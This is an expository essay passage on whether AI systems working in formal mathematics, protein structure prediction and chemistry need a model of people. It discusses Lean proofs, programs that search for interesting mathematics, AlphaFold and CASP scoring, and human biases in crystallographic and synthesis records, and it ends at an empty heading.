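One way to find out would be to train a prover only on formal proofs, with the names and comments removed. This was hardly practical when Poesia and colleagues wrote, because one of the largest collections of formal proofs held only about 500 megabytes. Machine-written proofs could now provide much more. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that the Riemann proof is longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Such proofs would still carry indirect human traces, because the machines that wrote them had learned from people, but a prover trained on them would have much less to model anyone from.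 Even if it did well, Shah's bet against reasoning about science in general without learning from people would still stand, because most of science has no equivalent of a proof checker.

### Checking what the statement means

Lean can check that a proof proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to check that this is the statement people had in mind.

Minimo's group theory is a small example of how a theorem can follow from the axioms but be false of the subject they were meant to describe. Poesia and colleagues describe the subject as abstract groups, but their axioms include commutativity, the rule that a combined with b always equals b combined with a. Many groups don't obey it. The moves of a Rubik's Cube form a group, and turning the right face and then the top gives a different result from turning the top and then the right face. To undo the two turns, a player has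 to reverse the last one first. With the extra axiom, a checker would accept a proof that the turns can be undone in either order. Each step would be valid, but the theorem would hold only for commutative groups, not for groups in general. The slip does not affect Minimo's results on human-written theorems, which came from logic and arithmetic, but a mathematician who applied such a theorem to the Rubik's Cube would get a wrong result.

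People have already done this work for the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that their project to build the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib included a formal statement of the hypothesis. Writing such a statement takes some care because the zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore assigns it a value at 1, and the formal hypothesis explicitly excludes that point. A mathematician writing for colleagues would not mention the exclusion.

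International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that after Alpöge released the proof, two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matches Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers then verified the steps. The Lean and Mathlib organizations certified both the statement and the proof within a day, which would have been much harder if Alpöge and Claude had written their own definition of the zeta function somewhere in the 17 million lines.

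Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers divides the work in the same way. Reviewers carefully check new problems before they are accepted, and a program verifies the solutions. The reviewers need to know how mathematicians use words, including what they leave unsaid, which is a modest model of people. A prover that is given the formal statement doesn't need this model, but one that is given the problem in English has to infer what the writer meant.

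## Can a system that knows nothing of people tell which mathematics is worth doing?

A prover that starts from a formal statement can ignore people only because somebody has already picked the statement. Picking is hard because nearly everything that follows from a set of axioms is worthless. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) illustrates this with the word "and". Joining ten true statements in pairs gives about 100 new ones, such as "2 + 2 = 4 and 7 is prime", and joining those in pairs gives about 10,000. After j rounds, k statements grow to about k^(2^j). Seven rounds turn the original ten into about 10¹²⁸, and nobody learns anything from them that wasn't in the first ten.

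People have worked out only a tiny part of the mathematics that can be proved, and Barkeshli and colleagues ask what distinguishes that part from the rest. They suggest looking in three places. The first is the structure of all proofs, in which some statements may stand out no matter who studies them. The second is the structure of human mathematics, where a statement may matter because it connects two fields that people happen to have developed. The third is human or social reasons. For instance, a conjecture becomes important when it has resisted proof for centuries, and much of mathematics grew out of attempts to describe the physical world.

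A machine could find a statement that stands out among all proofs without knowing anything about people. To find one that stands out within human mathematics, it would need the results people have accumulated. Those results reflect the people who produced them, but the machine could use them without predicting what anyone thinks. Only the human and social reasons for valuing a statement seem to require a model of humans. If the structure of all proofs turns out to have no notable features, Barkeshli and colleagues write, then machines that are to discover mathematics "must first understand us".

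### Proof length as a measure of importance

Barkeshli and colleagues offer a measure of a statement's importance that does not mention people. They call it efficiency:

E(P) = m(P) / l(P).

Here l(P) is the length of the statement P, and m(P) is the complexity of its simplest proof, meaning the total length of the statements in that proof. A statement of length 10 whose simplest proof has complexity 5,000 scores 500, while one of length 200 whose simplest proof has complexity 400 scores only 2. Quoting the first statement saves a great deal of work, but quoting the second is not much easier than proving it again.

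No program can compute this measure over all proofs. If a program searches for a million years without finding a proof, the statement may have no proof or only a very long one, and no general method can tell which. Even after the program finds a proof, showing that it is the simplest means ruling out every simpler one, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length.

A program can instead look for the simplest proof from a limited stock of results. This is a finite task, but the score then depends on which results are in the stock. If someone proves a lemma that gives the statement of length 10 a proof of complexity 50, the score drops from 500 to 5 for anyone who has the lemma. A major result can therefore become a routine corollary a century later. Octopus mathematicians who had proved things in a different order would rank the same theorems differently.

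The stock is also needed to handle theorems joined by "and". Take two unrelated theorems, each of length 10 with a simplest proof of complexity 5,000, so that each scores 500. Joining them gives a statement of length 20, ignoring the "and". A proof from the axioms has to prove both halves and then join them, so its complexity is about 10,020 and the statement scores 501. If the stock already contains both theorems, the proof only has to quote and join them, which brings its complexity down to 40 and the score to 2. The version of the measure that covers all proofs therefore rates a pointless combination as highly as its parts. The version that avoids this mistake depends on what has already been proved, whether by people or by a machine with its own growing library. Minimo had no such library.

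Length also depends on the language. "Prime" is a single word because people found primes worth naming, while a condition nobody has named has to be spelled out in full. What already interests people will therefore tend to score higher in a language they designed.

Barkeshli and colleagues also consider how far mathematics can be compressed. Definitions built on earlier definitions shorten proofs much as lemmas do. The longest proof in Mathlib in October 2025 took up about 600 lines, but written out in Lean's most basic terms it would have a length of about 10¹⁰⁴. A proof that some long, patternless logical formula has no solution usually can't be shortened much, and few people would care about it. Even a machine a billion times faster than a person could not work through 10¹⁰⁴ steps, so any reasoner, not just one with a human memory, would have to keep to mathematics that compresses well.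 Compressibility therefore narrows down which mathematics is worth doing but doesn't settle it, because much compressible mathematics may be of no interest to anyone.

### Programs that look for interesting mathematics

Researchers have tried to mechanize mathematical taste for half a century. Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), described a program that began with 115 simple concepts about sets and 250 rules of thumb. The program used the rules to invent new concepts, look for examples and estimate how interesting each concept was.

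One rule is to look at the inputs that give a function's most extreme outputs, if its outputs can be put in order. AM could apply this to the function that lists a number's divisors. Apart from 1, the numbers with the shortest lists are the primes. Another rule is that if very few things satisfy a condition, a weaker condition may be more interesting. AM found hardly any pairs of equal sets, so it loosened equality to "has the same length as", which is a first step toward the idea of number.

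AM rediscovered the natural numbers, multiplication, factors and primes. It also conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, though it could not prove anything. On its own it found no mathematics that was new to humanity. AM's rules rated each concept as it worked, but Lenat judged the results, accepting that people can tell only in hindsight which concepts are worthwhile.

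Lenat's program AM had no model of humans. He chose mathematics partly because the program would not need to understand natural language. But he wrote its rules by working backward from discoveries people had made, so AM was following human taste in the form of fixed instructions.

A later analysis found that AM also had human help from its programming language. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1983) asked why AM had succeeded and why the same approach did much worse at discovering new rules of thumb. They concluded that how a program represents its concepts is crucial. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs. According to the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's 1987 summary of their explanation, the critical factor was that mathematical concepts are concise in Lisp.

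A short Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then applying the same test to the rest. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a program that tests only whether the lists have the same length, so a crude change to the code produces a meaningful mathematical idea. The same kind of change would probably just break a program for booking flights. People had designed Lisp around a mathematical notation for functions, so AM was searching a space in which useful concepts lay close together.

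This advantage did not last. AM could not find good new rules for the fields it opened up, and Lenat and Brown thought this was what ultimately limited it. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

The program HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues described in 2000, used a small set of general construction rules and several hand-written measures of interest. One measure, applicability, is the share of known cases that fit a concept. Eight of the numbers from 1 to 20 are prime, so "prime" would score 0.4 on those cases. Another, comprehensibility, is one divided by the number of steps it took to build the concept, and doesn't depend on whether anyone understands it.

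HR's best-known invention was the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9), and 3 divides 9. Two mathematicians had already defined these numbers in 1990 under another name. The human editors of the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences judged HR's sequences and accepted several of them.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a measure of interest instead of writing one by hand. Their system, Fermat, uses construction rules like HR's. For instance, it can turn "x times z equals y" into "there is some z for which x times z equals y", which means x divides y. An automatic prover tests its conjectures. A short program scores each new concept for interest, and the scores guide what Fermat develops next.

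To improve the scoring program, the researchers had a language model write candidates. They ran Fermat with each candidate for 60 seconds at a time and counted how many it found of 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook. They then gave the language model the most successful candidates and had it write new ones, repeating the process for 64 rounds. This is the FunSearch method, to which Tsoukalas and colleagues added a step that saves useful pieces of code for reuse. The table gives the average number of textbook items found in a run.

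| How Fermat chose what to develop | Starting from zero, "the next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| HR's comprehensibility measure | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Measures that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Measures evolved with FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Measures evolved with saved pieces of code | 9.6 | 24.0 |

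Starting from the smaller set, Fermat rediscovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. Starting from basic arithmetic, it also reached powers and primes. It found few of the textbook's conjectures, and even its best measures gave equality too high a score, so it produced many redundant or empty statements.

The evolved measures use only features such as how many examples a concept has and which rules produced it, so they contain no human model. But they survived because they led Fermat to things that people had put in a textbook, so they carry traces of human judgment. Because the same 180 items were used for both tuning and scoring, the 24 hits don't show that the measures would recognize good mathematics anywhere else.

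HR's comprehensibility measure is better evidence that a measure can work without any knowledge of people. It only favors concepts that take few steps to build, yet it found nearly twice as many textbook items as random choice did, so some of what people find interesting seems to follow from simplicity. But an introductory textbook is an easy test, because it begins with the simplest concepts.

### Understanding as the goal

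All these programs treat mathematics as a collection of concepts and theorems, some better than others. In his 1993 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston argued instead that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. "What we are producing is human understanding," he wrote. A beginner with a computer might print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they wanted understanding rather than a list. Appel and Haken's proof that four colors are enough for any map relied on a huge computation and caused much controversy. Thurston thought that few people doubted the theorem, and that critics were unhappy because they still did not understand why it was true.

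Thurston also drew on his own career. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought good questions remained, but his papers were hard for outsiders to follow and left others little to understand or discover for themselves. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking and sent notes to about 1,200 people, and that field flourished.

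If Thurston is right, a theorem's value depends partly on who is going to learn it. He could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts would need an hour's lecture before they began to understand. For other parts, the reverse was true. To choose results for the understanding they would bring, a system would have to predict what its readers already knew and what would confuse them, which would require a model of people.

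*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget Thurston was defending his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited it as an example of insight without a fully published proof. They answered him in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, saying that understanding comes on many levels and that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience. Many mathematicians need a detailed proof they can rely on. This objection concerns how people reach understanding but doesn't address whether understanding is the goal.

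Thurston also wrote that formal proofs were out of reach for the time being and mostly irrelevant. They are now within reach, and machines can produce correct proofs that their human authors may not understand. Theoretical computer science has already changed its rules in response. The organizers of the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. Feige (2026) reports in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences.

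Each submission to STOC 2027 must come with a video, normally 20 to 30 minutes, in which at least one human author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to cover the main ideas of the proof, the difficulties and why the results are interesting. AI may help with the slides, but the author has to give the talk and appear in the recording. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits.

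Understanding has thus become a limited part of the success criterion. Reviewers still mainly judge the paper, and they don't have to watch the video. The organizers call the rules an experiment, and their reasons are partly practical, since they want speakers who can answer questions and they want to limit the number of submissions. The previous two meetings each drew about 800, and the STOC list for 2027 shows 1,665 even with a limit of five per author. The rules also test whether the author understands the result, which mattered less to Thurston than whether everyone else would.

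### Usefulness for further proofs

A system might be able to judge a result by how much it helps to prove other results, without aiming at human understanding. HR's productivity measure similarly counted how often later constructions used a concept. Barkeshli and colleagues discuss several versions of this idea. A theorem might be important because it shortens many other proofs, or because it links distant parts of mathematics, as happened in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

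For definitions, they give a formula that measures the saving:

saving = length of the library − length of the new definition − length of the library rewritten to use it.

Suppose a library contains 10,000 symbols, and one expression of 50 symbols occurs in it 30 times. Replacing each occurrence with a one-symbol name removes 1,500 symbols and adds 30. The definition of the name adds another 50, so the library becomes 1,420 symbols shorter. A definition used only once would make the library longer. A machine can do this calculation without knowing what people find interesting.

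But a result has to be useful for something. If every provable statement counts equally, so do the endless statements made by joining others with "and", and a lemma that helps prove billions of these will look important. Barkeshli and colleagues are not sure that anyone can define a suitable way to give complicated statements less weight when there are so many of them.

Their alternative is to fix a simple, very large class of problems. A program could draw equations at random and ask the system for whole-number solutions, or for a proof that there are none. The system would keep whatever theorems and concepts helped it do better. Somebody still has to choose the class, but whole-number equations are so basic that the octopus builders might well choose them too. The random draws would reveal very little about the chooser. Researchers have rarely used tests like this, so nobody knows how much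 of human mathematics such a system would rediscover.

Such a system might well develop mathematics that people find dull. Libraries of formal proofs already contain many definitions and lemmas that people consider trivial but the software needs. A machine with a far larger memory than a person's would benefit from different shortcuts. This would not matter to developers who only want a stronger prover and are content to choose its problems themselves.

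Barkeshli and colleagues go further. They write that what ultimately matters is how much a machine's discoveries help or interest people, and they suggest tracking how often people later use the concepts it finds. A system trained on that measure would learn what mathematicians like.

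## Was protein structure predicted without a model of people?

Biologists can tell whether a predicted protein shape is right without asking whether anyone finds it interesting. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are small molecules of 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its chain folds around a pocket, where an iron-containing molecule picks up and releases oxygen.

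Biologists know the amino acid sequences of billions of proteins, but measuring the shape of just one can take months or years. By 2021 they had determined the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins. Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence had been an open problem for more than 50 years when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, the program Shah used as an example, largely solved it for single chains.

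### How AlphaFold 2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that starts from a protein's sequence and the sequences of its evolutionary relatives. Search programs find the related sequences in large databases and line them up in a table, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain.

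The columns contain clues about the protein's shape. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein and carry opposite charges. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 12 makes the two repel, so organisms with that mutation tend to do better if the charge at position 80 has also reversed. If the two columns change together across hundreds of species, the positions are probably close together in space, even though they are 68 places apart in the chain.

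A second table, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of positions, so a chain of 100 amino acids has 10,000 entries. Each entry encodes how two positions are related. The network passes information back and forth between the tables, and it adjusts the pairs in triangles to keep them consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.)

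The structure module then converts the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and repeatedly moves and turns them. The pieces can separate from their neighbors, so the module can correct one part of the protein without disturbing the rest. The network then takes its output as new input and repeats the process.

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that people have determined by experiment. Training penalized the distance between the predicted and measured positions of the atoms. The researchers also used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, then trained a new network on a mixture of the first network's more confident predictions and the measured structures.

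These inputs are sequences and, where available, the measured coordinates of related proteins. None of them describes what anyone believes, wants or does. The feedback is results-based, because it depends only on where the atoms are. The knowledge people built into the network's design was of geometry and evolution. Unlike the language models that proved theorems in 2026, AlphaFold 2 didn't learn from anything people had written about its subject.

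### A contest with rules made by people

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Experimenters give the organizers structures they haven't yet published, and the entrants receive only the sequences. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, and the next best method's was 2.8 Å.

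*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the 2024 round, the field could predict the overall fold of every single-domain target. A domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit. Entrants still had trouble with shortened sequences, irregular regions and proteins that change shape when they bind a partner. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* adds that predictions succeed mainly for proteins with at least a distant relative of known structure. At the 2026 round in Rome, a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their results.

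People chose how CASP would score the entries. A standard score, GDT_TS, counts the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions and averages the four percentages. A stricter version, GDT_HA, uses 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The choice can change the winner, as in this invented example:

| Percentage of amino acids within | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
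| 0.5 Å | 20 | 60 |
| 1 Å | 50 | 65 |
| 2 Å | 70 | 70 |
| 4 Å | 90 | 75 |
| 8 Å | 100 | 80 |
| **GDT_TS** | **77.5** | **72.5** |
| **GDT_HA** | **57.5** | **67.5** |

Somebody had to decide whether a prediction that is roughly right everywhere should score higher than one that is very accurate in most places and badly wrong in the rest. CASP's organizers also split large proteins into parts before scoring, and they score two domains together only if most entrants can predict how the domains fit together. This makes the test depend partly on what other researchers can do. But once the organizers have fixed the rules, an entrant can only score well by putting atoms in the right places. AlphaFold 2 did not train on CASP's score.

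Some newer systems rely on language models, but these are usually trained on protein sequences. The research organization Biohub (2026) trained the model behind its predictor ESMFold2 on about 2.8 billion of them. General-purpose AI agents, by contrast, have learned from a great deal of human writing. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that coding agents predict structures reasonably well when they can use databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without them. The agents' training on human writing did not make up for the missing data.

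### Which proteins people measured

People have much more influence on the Protein Data Bank, which now holds more than 250,000 structures. Wankowicz (2025), in *Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis*, writes that membrane proteins and flexible or disordered proteins account for roughly 20 to 30 percent of genes but less than 2 percent of entries. Drug targets, enzymes and other valuable human proteins are overrepresented.

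Some of this comes from the proteins themselves. Small, soluble ones are easier to crystallize, and the octopus builders from Davidad's test would have found the same. But they would probably not have shared our interest in human proteins, which made up more than 49,000 of some 175,000 structures in 2021, according to *Impact of structural biologists and the Protein Data Bank*. An older analysis, *Exploring dynamics of protein structure determination and homology-based prediction*, compared proteins that researchers had chosen to study with those first solved by structural genomics projects, which work through proteins systematically. The chosen proteins tended to come from parts of the protein world with many related families, while the others looked much more like a random sample.

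The skew extends to the evolutionary data. Orlando, Raimondi and Vranken (2016), in *Observation selection bias in contact prediction and its implications for structural bioinformatics*, found that proteins with a known structure had about six times as many known relatives as other proteins. They suspect medical and biological interest is the main reason, though they could not establish this. When they tested two older prediction methods on proteins with a more typical number of relatives, performance fell by 50 to 60 percent.

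AlphaFold 2 is also much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, so it probably does better on the kinds of proteins people have cared about. But some of its sequences come from DNA in soil and seawater, where nobody picked the species one by one. When Jumper and colleagues removed two databases rich in such sequences, the average score on the 2020 targets fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale.

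People also choose the recipes for growing crystals. Many add polyethylene glycol (PEG), a polymer that helps force proteins out of solution. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues write that 36 percent of entries in the Protein Data Bank report PEG, compared with a true success rate of 59 percent. They infer that crystallographers have been too slow to try something new.

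The comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets a share of recipes against a share of proteins. The 36 percent comes from *Analysis of crystallization data in the Protein Data Bank* (Kirkwood, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2015), which found PEG in 15,910 of 44,063 successful recipes. The 59 percent probably comes from a 1976 experiment the paper mentions, in which PEG crystallized 13 of 22 proteins. If three additives each worked on 59 percent of proteins and experimenters used them equally often, each would appear in only a third of the successful recipes, without any bias. The 36 percent is also uncertain, since *Predicting the Effect of Chemical Factors on the pH of Crystallization Trials* puts the share at around 70 percent. Whatever the share, AlphaFold 2 doesn't take the recipes as input, so they can affect it only through which proteins crystallized and in what shape.

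### Proteins with other molecules

The database's skews matter more for newer programs such as AlphaFold 3, which predict how a protein binds a ligand, often a small molecule such as a drug. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four of these programs on 2,600 complexes released after the programs' training data ended. For each complex, they found the most similar training example by comparing the protein's pocket and the way the ligand sat in it. The programs were right less often when that example was less similar. When there was a close match, copying the ligand's position from it worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3.

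The test complexes reflect what people were worried about. The largest group of similar complexes contains 171 structures of an enzyme from the virus that causes COVID-19, and the next largest contains 136 protein kinases with drug-like inhibitors. But the programs usually predicted the pocket well and went wrong on unfamiliar ligand positions, and Škrinjar and colleagues do not blame these failures on neglected proteins.

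Other tests support the same conclusion. In *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes*, AlphaFold 3 was right on 47.2 percent of 36 unseen complexes of proteins with lipids (fats and related molecules), compared with up to 80.5 percent on a popular set of drug-like complexes. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87 percent of that popular set was fairly similar to the training data. However, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that such programs can accurately place ligands unlike those they trained on. AlphaFold 3 put 94 percent of the ligands in roughly the right spot, but the study used a single enzyme, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar proteins.

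Training on more structures can improve predictions. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that five drug companies used 20,167 of their private structures to further train OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3. It then made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test complexes, up from about a third. The companies filled a gap left by people's choices about what to publish, without giving the program any information about people.

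### Traces without a human model

AlphaFold reflects many human choices, such as which proteins went into the database it was trained on, but that doesn't by itself make it a model of people. If a lottery had happened to pick the same proteins, it would have produced the same AlphaFold. AlphaFold can learn that kinases are common in the database without learning that people study them because they want to cure cancer.

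A little knowledge of people might help AlphaFold in one way. Jumper and colleagues write that it learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Many proteins change shape when they bind another molecule, and the experimenter often decides whether that molecule is in the crystal. A network that could predict what experimenters add would therefore predict structures slightly better, much as estimating the players' skill helped Karvonen's chess network. In one CASP target, AlphaFold 2 arranged the side chains correctly around a zinc ion, though it doesn't explicitly predict the ion. This probably reflects only chemistry, because zinc binds to many proteins in nature. With a drug company's inhibitor, the same ability might partly reflect the habits of crystallographers. Even then, knowing what goes into a crystal would hardly help a system predict what its operators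 will overlook.

AlphaFold contains a great deal of knowledge about human bodies. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021) applied it to nearly all human proteins, when decades of experiments had determined the structure of only 17 percent of the amino acids in them. These proteins include the brain's dopamine receptors, but the shape of those receptors reveals no more about what a person wants than the shape of a liver enzyme does. Someone might use such knowledge to design a poison, which is a serious danger but a different one from a system that manipulates people. The distinction between modeling bodies and modeling minds would disappear only at a much larger scale, as in a complete simulation of a working brain, which would also predict what the person believes.

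### From structure to medicine

Drug developers use protein structures to judge whether a drug could act on a protein and to make candidate molecules bind more tightly. Biohub used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind five targets important in cancer and immunology, then tested the designs in the laboratory. Instruments can measure how tightly a molecule binds, so this part of the work still needs no model of people.

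Dosing is different because patients forget tablets. Suppose a drug's level in the blood halves every 12 hours, and patients are supposed to take a tablet that often. A patient who misses one will fall to a quarter of the peak level before the next tablet, instead of half. The halving time is a fact about bodies, but to choose between this tablet and a slower-acting one taken once a day, somebody has to estimate how often patients forget, and that takes a model of people.

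Clinical trials also require a model of people. Researchers usually don't tell patients whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, because people who expect to feel better often report that they do. A painkiller's success is judged by patients' own ratings of their pain from 0 to 10, which no scan can prove wrong. A system could design a molecule to fit a given receptor and leave the rest to doctors, but to make a painkiller that patients will find worth taking, somebody has to predict how they will weigh the relief against the nausea.

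## Do chemical records describe nature or the habits of chemists?

Chemists can check with X-rays whether a reaction has produced a crystal, but their records also depend on which reactions they decided to try. If a database contains no reaction between two ingredients, the ingredients may not react, or perhaps nobody has mixed them. A program that learns from the database can't distinguish these cases, so it may learn chemists' habits along with chemistry. Jia and colleagues tried to separate the habits from the chemistry by running hundreds of reactions under random conditions.

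### Popular ingredients

They mainly studied a family of crystals that contain metal, oxygen and an amine (an organic molecule with nitrogen in it). To make one, a chemist seals the ingredients in a pressure vessel with water and heats them. Different amines give crystals with different structures and properties, so anyone looking for new materials has good reason to try many of them. Publishers require chemists to deposit their crystal structures in the Cambridge Structural Database, which held 5,010 structures of this kind, made with 415 amines. Seventy of the amines (17 percent) appeared in 79 percent of the structures.

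The popular amines might be better, so Jia and colleagues looked for explanations other than habit. They ruled out technical difficulty because chemists have used the method for over 50 years and the ingredients put no special strain on the equipment. They also argued that a search for useful properties should have produced more variety, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. To rule out cost and availability, they picked 55 amines that major suppliers sell in 5-gram quantities. Of these, 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 did not appear in the database. Prices did not differ significantly between the groups.

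That left reactivity, which they tested in the laboratory. They mixed each amine with the same vanadium and boron ingredients, using about ten random combinations of acidity and amount, for 548 reactions in all. The students who ran and graded the reactions did not know which amines were popular. A reaction succeeded only if it produced single crystals larger than about 0.01 millimeters, big enough for an ordinary X-ray measurement.

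At least one reaction succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63 percent) and for 21 of the 28 others (75 percent). If popularity made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favor of the less popular amines about a quarter of the time. The experiment gives no sign that popular amines work better, and Jia and colleagues concluded that chemists keep choosing ingredients they already know to work. They did not investigate the psychological cause. For instance, chemists might favor symmetrical molecules because they find them attractive or because they remember them more easily, and the records would look the same either way.

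The test included so few amines that it could have missed a modest advantage. The popularity figures also cover many metals, whereas the experiments used only vanadium and boron, so some amines may be popular because they work well with other metals.

### Learning from random reactions

The same laboratory had notebooks on 557 earlier reactions with vanadium and boron, which three students had run over three years. The students had started from a published recipe and had run almost every reaction at its pH of 8. The random reactions showed that a higher pH does tend to work better, but that crystals can form over a wide pH range.

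Jia and colleagues trained models to predict whether a reaction would produce good crystals, one group on the students' reactions and another on the random ones. They kept only the 37 amines found in both datasets, so the datasets differed only in the reaction conditions. They then tested the best model from each group on 110 new reactions, using 11 amines that neither model had seen.

| | Trained on 467 reactions chosen by students | Trained on 370 random reactions |
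|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were correct | 69% | 79% |
| Successful reactions that the model recognized | 46% | 85% |
| Amines with a correctly predicted success, out of 7 that had any success | 5 | 7 |

Only 41 of the 110 test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63 percent of the time. The model trained on the students' reactions did little better. The two models disagreed about 23 reactions. The model trained on the students' reactions predicted failure for all 23 and was wrong about 16 of them.

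The comparison favors the model trained on random reactions in one respect, because the test reactions were random too. A test on typical chemists' experiments might have given a different result. The random conditions also partly reflected chemists' habits. Jia and colleagues drew them from a distribution that peaked at published practice, so they provide less evidence about conditions far from anything chemists have tried.

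In a follow-up experiment, the researchers ran 100 reactions that one model predicted would succeed and the other predicted would fail. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other ruled out. These predictions were correct in 16 of 20 cases for the model trained on the students' reactions and in 12 of 20 for the model trained on random reactions. For six more amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted successes that the other ruled out, and at least one reaction worked for each amine. Data from habitual choices seem good enough near familiar recipes, but a model trained on them rules out many reactions that would work.

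Neither model represents a chemist, though. The preference for pH 8 is only a human trace.

### Predicting the usual recipe

Larger collections of published reactions have the same problem. Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, studied Suzuki coupling, a common reaction used to join two ring-shaped pieces of a molecule. They trained neural networks on more than 10,000 published examples to predict which solvent and which base (an ingredient that neutralizes acid) a chemist had used. For comparison, they guessed the most popular choice every time.

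For the base, the popular choice was right 77 percent of the time and the best simple network 81 percent. For the solvent, the network's first guess was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the popular choice, but with three guesses the gap shrank to 81 percent against 76. Beker and colleagues concluded that the networks offered little beyond popularity, which is fair for the base but slightly understates the network's advantage for the solvent.

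But a prediction counted as correct if it matched what a chemist had done, so even a perfect score would not show that a network had found the best conditions. According to *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization*, models that predict conditions directly are generally built to predict the ones chemists use most often, regardless of how much product those conditions yield.

Sun and David (2024), in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, give an example of what a model trained on published recipes would miss. Sun had helped extract 31,782 published recipes for making materials by heating powders together. Of the recipes for a well-known family of superconductors, 80 percent start from barium carbonate, which needs many hours of baking with pauses to regrind the powder. With barium peroxide, the reaction can take 25 minutes. Chemists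 have some reason to avoid barium peroxide, because it slowly changes in air and so is harder to weigh accurately, but a model trained on these recipes would hardly ever suggest it. The recorded baking times may not show how long a reaction needs either, because chemists often leave a reaction in the oven overnight.

Sun learned more from the recipes by thinking about the chemists who wrote them. A chemist who reports ordinary ingredients and a round temperature such as 900 °C probably succeeded quickly, while one who reports unusual ingredients or a temperature such as 835 °C probably struggled with the obvious recipe first. Sun therefore looked for odd recipes and found one for an oxide of strontium, iron and molybdenum, in which the inventors combined strontium and iron before adding molybdenum.

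Sun and David explain that this helps because three grains of powder rarely meet at one point, so the ingredients mostly react two at a time. If strontium and molybdenum react first, they use 93 percent of the energy the whole reaction can release, leaving little to drive the final step. Strontium and iron use only 25 percent. Sun found 20 more recipes that fit the pattern, and later experiments, some by a robotic laboratory, supported the idea.

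A simple model of humans, a guess about how chemists behave when a recipe fails, helped Sun discover a fact about powders. The fact has nothing to do with people, and a laboratory could have found it by trying many orders of mixing. But Sun used existing records, and had to know something about the chemists who wrote them to read them well.

### Recognizing the chemist

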